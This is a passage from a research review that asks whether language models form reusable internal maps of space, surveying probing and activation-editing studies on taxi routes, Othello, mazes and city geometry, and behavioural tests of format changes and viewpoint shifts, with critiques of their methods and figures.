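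Random walks look much better for learning a map, but the model trained on them had 39 times as much data as the shortest-path model. The noisy model is a fairer comparison for the random-walk model, with the same number of weights and about a third of the data, and it did no better than the shortest-path model.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that each model's routes implied. They concluded that the random-walk model's world model was incoherent, because even its map had streets with physically impossible directions.

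In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) dispute this after examining the random-walk model's hidden states. They identified the taxi's position by comparing a hidden state with the average hidden state for each intersection, and were at least 90% accurate at 99.6% of intersections. They then edited the position by subtracting the hidden-state direction for the current intersection and adding the one for a neighbouring intersection. The model's next turn was correct for the new location in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% when they used the directions of random intersections and 0% without the edit.

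The model also had a "goal compass", a direction in the hidden state that indicated which way the destination lay. Setting the compass to north made the taxi head north. Without it, the model still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations.

Beckmann and colleagues attribute the impossible streets to the model losing track of its position on a good internal map. The model represents 4,516 intersections in a small part of a 1,600-number hidden state, so their directions overlap. When the signal for the true position is weak, the signal for a wrong intersection can dominate. This happens most often on long rides that are still far from their destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test used to draw the map.

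Their re-examination of the compression test particularly weakens the earlier conclusion. In all 146 pairs of routes they inspected, both hidden states gave the correct shared intersection, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. Those failures came from errors later in the ride.

Losing track of its location may not be the only reason the model fails on detours. When Beckmann and colleagues added a fixed vector after every move to strengthen the signal for the correct intersection, the success rate rose only from 63% to 72%. But this correction is crude, so the model may still have lost track of its location on some of the failed rides.

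Their results also support the original verdict on the other two models. Only 12.7% of intersections met the 90% standard in the shortest-path model, and 17.1% did in the noisy one. Edits to the position rarely worked. Both models had a working compass, perhaps an expected shortcut when routes always head for their destination. However, the 12.7% depends on the method, because Vafa and colleagues' linear probe had read the correct intersection from the shortest-path model 91% of the time.

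### Othello boards and mazes

The same argument about maps and shortcuts began with Othello, a game in which players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board and each move flips some of the opponent's discs. In 2022, Kenneth Li and his co-authors used probes to decode the board from Othello-GPT's hidden states. Their non-linear probes worked well, but their linear probes worked poorly.

Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg explained the difference in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The model represents discs as "mine" or "yours", depending on whose turn it is, rather than as black or white. Linear probes for these labels were very accurate, and editing the model's activations along the probes' directions changed which moves it predicted as legal.

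The "bag of heuristics" reading of 2024 concerns how the model computes the board. Later studies have mostly strengthened the evidence that models represent the board, without settling how they compute it. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and found that the models learned very similar board features, which the researchers consider much stronger evidence than earlier work provided. But networks trained on the same games could also learn similar local rules, so the result is also consistent with the "bag of heuristics" reading.

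*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) estimates how much of the board one could predict from where players have placed discs, ignoring flips. This baseline seems to be about 80%. A linear probe for black and white reaches 74.5%, so it is no evidence that the model tracks flips. The probe for "mine" and "yours" reaches 98.6%, which closes more than nine tenths of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

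Training data matters in Othello too. Vafa and colleagues applied their 2024 tests to two models. The one trained on synthetic games scored well and played almost perfectly after forced moves. The one trained on championship games usually failed to recognise that two openings leading to the same board were equivalent, and it broke down as soon as the researchers forced a move. Strong players choose from a narrow range of moves, much as shortest paths use a narrow range of turns.

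Transformers trained to solve mazes receive a list of which cells connect and must write out the path. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) found that a linear probe could reconstruct the entire maze from the hidden state of a single token. Because the prompt already contains every connection, this shows that the model gathers the information in one place but doesn't show that it worked out anything new.

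In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) tested whether such a representation guides the path. They trained two models on mazes of up to 6×6 cells and used sparse autoencoders to find features for individual connections between cells. Switching a feature on often made the model take a path through a connection that wasn't in the prompt. Switching features off worked less well, which Spies and colleagues take to mean that the models rely more on the presence of a connection than on its absence.

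One of their models shows that behavioural tests can underestimate what a model represents. It failed whenever the prompt listed more connections than the training prompts did, because it had learned a separate code for each position in the text and had none for the extra positions. But when the researchers added a connection by switching on the feature that represents it, which doesn't lengthen the prompt, the model used the connection correctly in 35% of cases. Its maze representation could therefore handle somewhat larger mazes than its input could. The shortest-path model that failed on 5×5 grids may have had a similar problem, since GPT-2 uses the same kind of position code.

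### One world, seven tasks

Each of these models learned a single task, whereas Martorell asks whether one representation serves several tasks. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) comes closest to testing this under controlled conditions.

The world consists of 5,075 real cities on a flat map. Each city has a random number as its name, and the models never receive coordinates, only solved problems such as "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769". The seven tasks are to find the distance between two cities, the compass direction from one to another, the angle formed by three cities, the area formed by three cities, the perimeter of a polygon, whether one city lies inside a group of others, and whether two lines between cities cross. There are a million examples of each task. The models are tiny, with six layers and hidden states of 128 numbers.

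Park first trained separate models on single tasks. The model trained only on the crossing task couldn't learn it, but linear probes recovered the coordinates from the other six models with an R² close to 1. The representations otherwise looked quite different. The distance model arranged the cities in threads, the angle model in a sheet and the compass model in separate clusters. Judging by the probes alone, all six models would have seemed to have learned the same map.

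Park compared the arrangements using *centred kernel alignment* (CKA). This method calculates how similar the hidden states are for every pair of cities in each model, then compares the two lists of similarities. A score of 1 means the arrangements match apart from rotation and overall size.

| Models compared | CKA (layer 5) |
|---|---|
| Crossing model, which learned nothing, and any other | Near 0 |
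| Models trained on different single tasks | As low as 0.48 |
| Models trained on different pairs of tasks | Above 0.84 |
| Two runs on the same pair of tasks | At least 0.89 |

The third row includes pairs of models with no task in common, such as one trained on distance and area and another trained on angle and compass direction. These models are nearly as similar to each other as two runs of the same training. Models could also learn crossing once Park combined it with any other task, presumably because they could use the map they learned from that task. In a model trained on all seven tasks, a plot of the two main axes of variation looked like a map of the world.

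So learning several tasks pushes a network towards a common map. This doesn't yet show that all seven tasks use it. Park tested this by adding 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, called Atlantis, rather than by editing a city's position to see whether all seven answers changed. Park fine-tuned the seven-task model on questions about the new cities in one task, mixed with some of the original data, and then tested the other six tasks on them. If there is one map and fine-tuning puts the new cities on it, the model should answer every kind of question about them.

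Fine-tuning on angles let the model use the Atlantis cities in all the tasks to a significant degree, while fine-tuning on distances let it use them only for distances. The distance data contained enough information to locate the cities, because the distances to three known cities are enough to locate a new one (unless the three lie on a line), and the model received at least 1,000 questions per Atlantis city on average.

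Distance questions even did harm when combined with other tasks. Park expected a model fine-tuned on two tasks to do about as well on each test as the better of the two models fine-tuned on one. For example, if training on angles alone brings compass questions about Atlantis 80% of the way to normal performance and training on distances alone brings them 10%, training on both should bring them about 80%. Of the 21 pairs of tasks, all those that fell clearly short of this expectation included distance.

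Park trained a probe on the hidden states for 4,000 ordinary cities and used it to locate the new cities in Atlantis. The probe's errors were nearly ten times as large after fine-tuning that included distance as after fine-tuning that didn't. A network twice as wide had the same problem. When Atlantis was in the training data from the start, the model placed its cities as accurately as any others, so their location wasn't the difficulty.

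Park suggests that training on distances makes the model store new cities in parts of the hidden state that the other tasks don't use. The model trained only on distances was also the least similar to the other single-task models, but with only one such task, it is hard to know whether that explains the separate storage. The experiment does show that a model can have a well-organised map shared across tasks and still fail to add new places to it.

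### Learning new tasks about a familiar world

In the inductive-bias test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tune a model on random labels for the states of a known world. They reported results in 2025 for a walker on a line of up to five positions and for Othello. On both of the test's scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

| Model | Same state, same answer | Different state, different answer |
|---|---|---|
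| Line of five: transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Line of five: transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Line of five: LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Othello: transformer, untrained | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Othello: transformer, trained | 0.70 | 0.62 |

All the language models discussed so far are transformers. The LSTM is an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time. On the line, next-move training helped the transformer treat equivalent walks alike. In Othello, it didn't help with this and made the model worse at telling boards apart, even though the trained Othello models almost always predicted legal moves.

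Vafa and colleagues found that the models tend to group states with the same legal next moves. On the line of five, all three inner positions allow the same moves, so three of the ten possible pairs of positions would be hard for such a model to distinguish. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to output the whole Othello board, its boards were often wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the true board.

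In their best-known example, a transformer learned to predict planets' orbits almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. But after it was fine-tuned to predict the force on each planet, its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for each of five samples of solar systems.

Their conclusion that the model relies on task-specific heuristics is persuasive for the orbits, because the implied law changed even when the task stayed the same. The Othello result has other possible explanations. Grouping by legal moves doesn't rule out a map, since Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping in the taxi model, alongside separate representations of nearly every intersection. The grouping may even help, because mistaking one intersection for another is harmless when both allow the same turns. Baumgartner and colleagues' random-walk model also grouped cells by their available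 moves, but only in its last layers, after the coordinates had formed.

Park's results also suggest that the inductive-bias test may miss a map the model already has, because the test depends on what fine-tuning changes, and fine-tuning can bypass the map. Vafa and colleagues might answer that a map is of little use if new tasks can't build on it. Some evidence supports this: models that did better on their test also learned new Othello tasks better, such as judging which player has more discs. The test is therefore a good measure of whether knowledge transfers, but a weaker measure of whether a shared representation exists.

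### What doesn't carry over to general text

These experiments show that next-token training can produce a map that guides a transformer's answers, but they can't show that it did so in LLaMA-3.1-8B, whose training differed in ways that could matter a great deal.

Models trained on small worlds get far more data about each place than general language models do. The taxi model's 4.7 billion training tokens amount to nearly 480,000 for each of Manhattan's 9,846 streets, while a particular room or street may appear only once, or never, in a general model's training data. Position also affects almost every prediction in the small worlds, whereas most sentences in ordinary text can be continued without knowing where anything is. An accurate map therefore improves a general model's predictions less, and the model has many other things to represent in the same hidden state.

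It is also unclear which kind of training data ordinary text resembles. People usually describe routes that lead somewhere, and these are closer to shortest paths than to random walks, so they should favour shortcuts. But people also write about the same places for many purposes, which is closer to Park's seven tasks and should favour a common map. However, Park's tasks share one set of coordinates by design, and the spatial facts in ordinary text may not.

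Baumgartner and colleagues' random-walk model is the most relevant in this section to Martorell's experiment, because it builds a new map from each prompt. But it was trained on a million grids of the same size in a single format, whereas LLaMA had to handle six formats without such training.

Vafa and colleagues applied their 2024 tests to eight models trained on general text, using puzzles about how three people are seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but its compression score was 0.21, and the best of the eight reached only 0.53. The scores were low because the models often allowed different further statements after two sets of clues that left the same seatings possible. The taxi model did poorly on the same kind of test even though it represented the right intersection, so we can't tell from the low scores whether GPT-4 lacked a model of the seats or had one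 and used it unreliably.

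## Performance when the format or the task changes

Most of the strongest language models are available only as a service, so outside researchers can't read their hidden states. But researchers can change a question and check whether the answers stay correct. A model with one reusable representation of space should lose little accuracy when someone presents a layout in a different format or asks a different question about it.

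A loss isn't proof that the representation is missing, because the model may also misread the layout or write its answer incorrectly. If reading, solving and writing fail independently,

accuracy = P(reads the layout) × P(solves it once read) × P(writes the answer correctly)

In Martorell's experiment, LLaMA-3.1-8B did much better with JSON coordinates than with drawn grids, possibly because it misread the grids more often. A model that always reads coordinates correctly but reads drawings correctly only 40% of the time will do 2.5 times as well with coordinates, even if it uses the same internal map for both. Equal accuracy wouldn't prove much either, since a model could use a separate method for each format or convert drawings to coordinates before it starts the task.

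### One maze, two formats

In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, Li, Zhu and colleagues gave four commercial models 50 mazes of each size, from 5×5 to 9×9 cells. One format was an *adjacency list*, which names every pair of connected cells, such as (0,0) and (0,1). The other was a text drawing, with # for a wall and a dot for open floor. The models had to give the shortest path as a series of coordinates, either directly or after written step-by-step reasoning (*chain of thought*). The table shows the results for 5×5 mazes.

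| Model | List, direct | Drawing, direct | List, step by step | Drawing, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 8% | 34% | 86% | 34% |
| GPT-5-mini | 32% | 32% | 30% | 32% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 0% | 0% | 78% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 14% | 16% | 74% | 30% |

Li, Zhu and colleagues emphasise that Gemini, when it reasoned in writing, fell from 86% with the list to 34% with the drawing. They conclude that the models rely on heuristics tied to one format rather than on abstract spatial understanding. The fall is far too large to be chance (52 points, 95% interval ±16). But when Gemini answered directly, it did better with the drawing than with the list. Written reasoning greatly improved its performance with the list but didn't help with the drawing.

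It makes sense that the models scored best with adjacency lists, the format where a spatial map is least necessary. One can find the goal with hardly any knowledge of space by starting at the first cell, listing its neighbours, then their neighbours, and continuing until the goal turns up. This method would work just as well if the cells had names like "apple" and "chair".

With written reasoning, all four models solved 26–34% of the 5×5 drawings and 8–16% of the 7×7 ones. Their scores differ much more elsewhere, so something about the drawings may be limiting all four. In the lists, walls lie between cells, whereas in the drawings a wall takes up a whole cell. Converting a 5×5 maze from a list to a drawing therefore takes at least a 9×9 array, in which the coordinates no longer match those in the list. The paper's example drawing doesn't show how the researchers handled this. It is a 4×4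 array with no solution, because both cells next to the exit are walls.

The scoring also counts a path only if it exactly matches the reference path, although the mazes contain loops and can have several equally short routes. GPT-5-mini matched the reference on 30% of the 5×5 lists. Yet when the researchers asked it which of two cells was closer to a third, using lists of the same size, it answered all 200 questions correctly, generally by writing out the shortest paths. It can evidently find short paths, so many of its failures were probably valid routes or answers in the wrong form. The strict scoring applies to both formats, so it can't explain Gemini's gap, but it makes the percentages a poor measure of spatial ability.

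Reading errors could account for the gap even if they were rare. If Gemini misread 4% of cells, it would read all 25 cells in a drawing correctly only 36% of the time (0.96²⁵). If it then solved 86% of the drawings it had read correctly, its accuracy would be 31%. One could check this by having the model convert each drawing into a list before solving it, and counting the mistakes in the list.

### A second question about the same maze

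A map is useful because it can answer more than one question. To see whether the models reuse what they have worked out, Li, Zhu and colleagues put four questions about distances into one prompt, with the fourth identical to the first, and compared the model's explanations for those two. One of their measures, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, and equals 1 for identical texts.

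On 5×5 mazes, GPT-5-mini scored 0.89 and Gemini 0.85, because both worked through the whole search again. Claude scored 0.40, and its responses often referred to its "previous analysis" or noted that the question was the same. Its accuracy on the first and fourth questions was identical at every maze size, as one would expect if it copied its answer, but that accuracy was mostly close to the 50% expected from guessing. DeepSeek scored 0.27 and tended to give only an answer the second time. Its accuracy rose from 50% to 84%, so it can't simply have repeated its first answers.

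The researchers conclude that models treat each question independently, which is true of Gemini and GPT-5-mini in this test but not of Claude. The test gives little evidence about whether the models have maps. Claude could copy an earlier answer from the prompt without having a map, and Gemini could have a good map and still write out the search because the prompt asked for an explanation.

Another test used the maze's centre, M, and its four corners: A (top left), B (top right), C (bottom left) and D (bottom right).

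| Question | Distances needed |
|---|---|
| Is A closer to M than to B? | A–M, A–B |
| Is D closer to M than to C? | D–M, D–C |
| Is B closer to C than to M? | B–C, B–M |

The third question was supposed to become easier after the first two, but answering it doesn't require any of the distances they produce. Asking whether A is closer to B than D is to C would have tested reuse directly. In every model, accuracy on the third question was within 3 points of the average for the other two, a difference within chance variation over 250 mazes. Gemini's responses sometimes referred to something already found in an earlier search, while the other three models' responses never did.

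Li, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is behavioural and that models may encode spatial structure without using it consistently. Given the problems with the drawings and the questions, the study shows that these models are sensitive to format and prompting, but not at which step they fail.

### Separating composition from expression

Nedungadi, Oehmcke and Lüdtke (2026), in *Autoregressive Mosaics*, measured one of those steps separately. Eight open models, trained only on text and code, wrote short programs that paint a picture on a 24×24 grid. In the translation task, the prompt gives the complete geometry, such as a red circle centred at row 12, column 12, with a radius of 10 cells. In the layout task, the prompt names something to draw, such as a flag, and the model has to decide where the parts go.

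All eight models had a median score of 1.0 on translation, where 1.0 means that the shapes coincided exactly with the specified ones. On layout, where a vision-language model rated the pictures from 0 to 5, average scores ranged from 1.75 for CodeLlama 34B to 3.57 for GLM-4 32B. CodeLlama averaged 0.98 on translation, so its poor layouts weren't due to an inability to write the code. Llama 3.1 8B, the model Martorell studied, averaged 0.93 on translation and 2.03 on layout.

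The difference between the tasks isn't purely spatial, because drawing a flag also requires knowledge of its design. The ratings are also rough. A second vision-language model ranked the eight models in the same order, but the two sets of ratings agreed only moderately on individual pictures.

Given the same prompts, every model got better layout scores when it wrote SVG, a common text format for drawings, than when it used the researchers' own commands. Nedungadi and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised drawings in SVG, which is plentiful on the web. If so, a high score in one format can come from familiarity with particular examples, and the lower score may be the better measure of spatial ability.

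The web page for *Autoregressive Mosaics* (Nedungadi, 2026) describes an earlier version of the project in which a model typed the picture as a grid of characters. Shapes drifted and broke apart, whereas code for rectangles and circles produced much more coherent pictures. A model writes characters in a single sequence, so it has to count positions in every row to keep a vertical edge straight. Reading a maze drawn in characters requires the same kind of counting, which is another reason to suspect that the models in the maze study had trouble before any spatial reasoning.

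Nedungadi and colleagues also probed the models' activations. They could decode a coarse layout before the model began to draw, but only to the extent that the prompt implied one. During drawing, the models kept track of what was already on the canvas rather than following a fixed plan. A model that draws poorly may therefore still represent some of the layout internally.

### Turning the viewer around

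A change of viewpoint is a stricter test than a change of wording, because the answer changes even though the layout doesn't. *Grid Spatial Understanding* (Sidhu and Hockenmaier, 2026) compares two ways of giving directions on a grid. Suppose someone at (0, 0) faces up the grid and follows the instruction "right 2, forward 1". With *cardinal* directions, "right" and "forward" always point the same way on the grid, so the walk ends at (2, 1). With *egocentric* directions, the walker turns right, takes two steps and then one more in the same direction, ending at (3, 0).

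In one task, the model receives a route as coordinates and has to write the instructions. In a simpler version without coordinates, it has to convert compass directions into turns. For example, going east after going north means turning right. Each score in the table is the share of 100 routes for which the model got every step right.

| Model | Cardinal | Egocentric | Compass to turns |
|---|---|---|---|
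| Llama-3.1-8B | 69% | 6% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 47% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 67% | 93% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first two columns both use coordinates as input, so misreading them can't explain the drop from 69% to 6%, or from 100% to 47%. The drops seem to come from mistakes about direction. In their written reasoning, the models often work out the new heading correctly and then continue as if they were still facing up the grid. In one case, GPT-4o was facing left, turned right and concluded that it now faced right, when it should have been facing up.

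These errors fit a model that represents the grid with fixed axes but can't reliably combine it with a heading. The model might well be able to reuse that representation for many questions that don't involve turning. But its trouble with headings would be a serious limitation for Martorell's purpose, because everyday uses of "left" and "right", as in the library prompt, depend on which way a person is facing.

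Jiang, Qin and Li (2026), in *SpatialText*, found a similar weakness in descriptions of real rooms. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model they tested, retrieved stated facts about equally well from egocentric and fixed-direction descriptions (93% and 94%). But on questions about relations between objects, it scored 43% with egocentric descriptions and 89% with fixed directions. There were only 28 egocentric questions of this kind, but the gap is much larger than the sampling error. The good scores on stated facts make it unlikely that the model couldn't follow the egocentric texts.

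Jiang and colleagues attribute many errors to word associations. If a person lies on their back with their head to the north, their left side is to the east, but models often answer west. They think the models pair "left" with "west" because the words often occur together. Another possibility is that the models represent the person as standing and facing north, which would put their left side to the west. Placing the person's head to the east would distinguish the two explanations. The correct answer would then be south, but a model that represented the person as standing and facing east would answer north, and one that relied on the word pair would still answer west.

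They also report that models do worse when a description fixes the entire layout than when it leaves some relations open, and infer that models reason about pairs of objects without combining them into a whole. Their figures don't support the reported difference as a general pattern, since the model did better with the complete description in 8 of the 14 comparisons for computer-generated scenes.

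### A test that people failed too

Pan and colleagues arranged their household questions in six levels. The first three cover facts in the description, the fourth covers viewpoints and global directions, the fifth covers changes after events such as moving an object, and the sixth requires a structured graph of the scene. In English, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored about 89% on single facts, roughly 25% on viewpoints, 57% on events and 71% on graphs. Across languages, every model that did reasonably well on single facts scored less than half as high on viewpoints.

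The format or language of a scene description can affect accuracy much more on one spatial task than on another. On viewpoints, GPT-4o got 34% with structured text and 32% with English sentences, so the wording wasn't the main obstacle. On events, it got 62% with structured text, 52% in English and 30% in Arabic.

Step-by-step prompts raised DeepSeek's viewpoint score by 32 points but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 16. Qwen scored 90% on a true-or-false question about rotation in English but 0–3% in most other languages. Guessing would score about 50%, so neither result is much evidence of how well the model understands rotation.

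In a small pilot, native speakers of all eight languages took the test under the same conditions, and all of them scored 0% on the viewpoint questions. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the limits of working memory when all the information comes as text, but a score of exactly zero could also mean that the items were unusually hard or the scoring too strict. People do have mental maps, so failing these questions doesn't show that a model lacks one.

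### Does practice on one task help with another?

If two tasks draw on the same representation, training on one should improve the other. In *SpartQA*, Mirzaee, Rajaby Faghihi and colleagues (2021) further trained earlier language models on automatically generated scene descriptions and questions about them. The models then did better on two other datasets, bAbI and boolQ. But boolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about general topics, so at least part of the gain probably came from better reading and inference rather than knowledge of space.

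Li, Zhu and colleagues found that training on large mazes carried over to small ones better than the reverse. They trained T5, a small language model, on 8,000 mazes of a single size. After training on 5×5 mazes, it solved 81% of new 5×5 mazes, 41% of 6×6 mazes and 9% of 9×9 mazes. After training on 9×9 mazes, it solved 54% of 9×9 mazes and 78% of 5×5 mazes. A model trained on 5×5 mazes has never had to use a coordinate above 4, so some of its failure on larger mazes may come from unfamiliar coordinates rather than from its method.

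Sidhu and Hockenmaier trained two small models on 3,000 examples per task. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 6% to 61% on egocentric instructions and from 9% to 99% on turning compass directions into turns, but fell from 69% to 57% on cardinal instructions. FlanT5, with fewer than a billion weights, reached 95% or more on all three tasks.

These gains don't require an understanding of space. With four possible headings and four possible next directions, a table with 16 entries is enough to convert compass directions into turns. FlanT5's results on locating objects also suggest it learned something narrow. After training, it scored 94.5 out of 100 when describing where one object was relative to another, but only 19.5 when describing where an object was relative to the viewer. In the first task, the viewer always faced the same way, so the model could ignore the heading.

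Neither experiment trained a model on one of these tasks and tested it on a different one. Sidhu and Hockenmaier suggest as future work that practice at following instructions might help a model write them. One could measure how much of the possible gain carries over:

transfer = (score after practising the other task − score before) / (score after practising this task − score before)

Llama scores 6% on egocentric instructions before training and 61% after practising the task itself. If practice at following instructions alone raised the score to 39%, transfer would be (39 − 6) / (61 − 6) = 0.6. The experiment would need a comparison with equally long training on a non-spatial task with the same answer format, because the *SpartQA* result shows that some of the benefit may be general.

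### How far the strongest models have come

In *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (ICLR 2025), Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues answer "Not yet." They adapted tests from research on people and animals, mostly in parallel text and image versions. The models of the time scored near chance on mental rotation, perspective taking and completing mazes, but did much better on some tests of attention and working memory, especially when these were given as text.

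That verdict is now out of date for text. In *MazeEval*, Einarsson (2025) had models move through mazes one step at a time, knowing only their position, the goal, the distance to the nearest wall in each direction and their own history. OpenAI's o3 solved every maze up to 15×15 and one 30×30 maze, but failed at 40×40. The other seven models never got beyond 12×12, and every failed attempt ended with the model returning to the same cell ten times.

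Einarsson also ran the same mazes with instructions in Icelandic. The largest maze that Claude Sonnet 4 solved fell from 12×12 in English to 8×8 in Icelandic, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 11×11 to 8×8. These limits come from only five mazes per size, but English had a clear advantage when he pooled the models' results. The coordinates and distances were identical in both languages, so the loss must come from the words around them. The language made no difference for o3, but o3 solved all its mazes, so the test couldn't reveal a gap, and Einarsson tried it on very few mazes larger than 15×15.

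By March 2026, Gemini-3-Pro could solve several of Sidhu and Hockenmaier's tasks perfectly. It also handled very long routes, fractional step lengths and turns that didn't follow the axes. Sidhu and Hockenmaier accept that it has this kind of spatial understanding, or has at least seen similar problems, perhaps in mathematics. But it scored only 0.62 out of 1 when they combined the tasks, so that it had to follow directions, pick out two structures from a list of blocks and describe their relative positions from its new viewpoint. It sometimes confused similar shapes or mixed up front and back.

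Some of that drop is expected when each step can introduce an error, so it isn't clear evidence that Gemini uses separate methods for the parts. The results are also more than six months old, and the newest models may do better. Similarly, the failures of particular models in the maze study and on the viewpoint questions don't show that language models in general can't do these things.

Success on these tests is equally weak evidence about how a model works internally. Most of the studies that looked for spatial units, features or directions in general language models used models with about 3 to 8 billion weights, whose hidden states anyone can record. The models with the best scores are closed, and many of them reason at length in writing. A model that writes "I am now facing west" after each turn can read its heading from its own text, so it may need much less of an internal map than a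 model that has to answer at once. We therefore can't use Gemini's perfect scores as evidence that Martorell's 286 units belong to a map, or infer how Gemini solves its tasks from the weak results for those units.

Llama-3.1-8B is the only model with both kinds of evidence, and its fine-tuned version could help connect them. The weights are open, and training raised accuracy on egocentric routes tenfold. Researchers could look, before and after training, for a direction that tracks the walker's heading, then steer along it to see whether the next instruction changes. They would need to have the model answer without written reasoning, or remove the heading from the text, because otherwise the model could get the heading from there.
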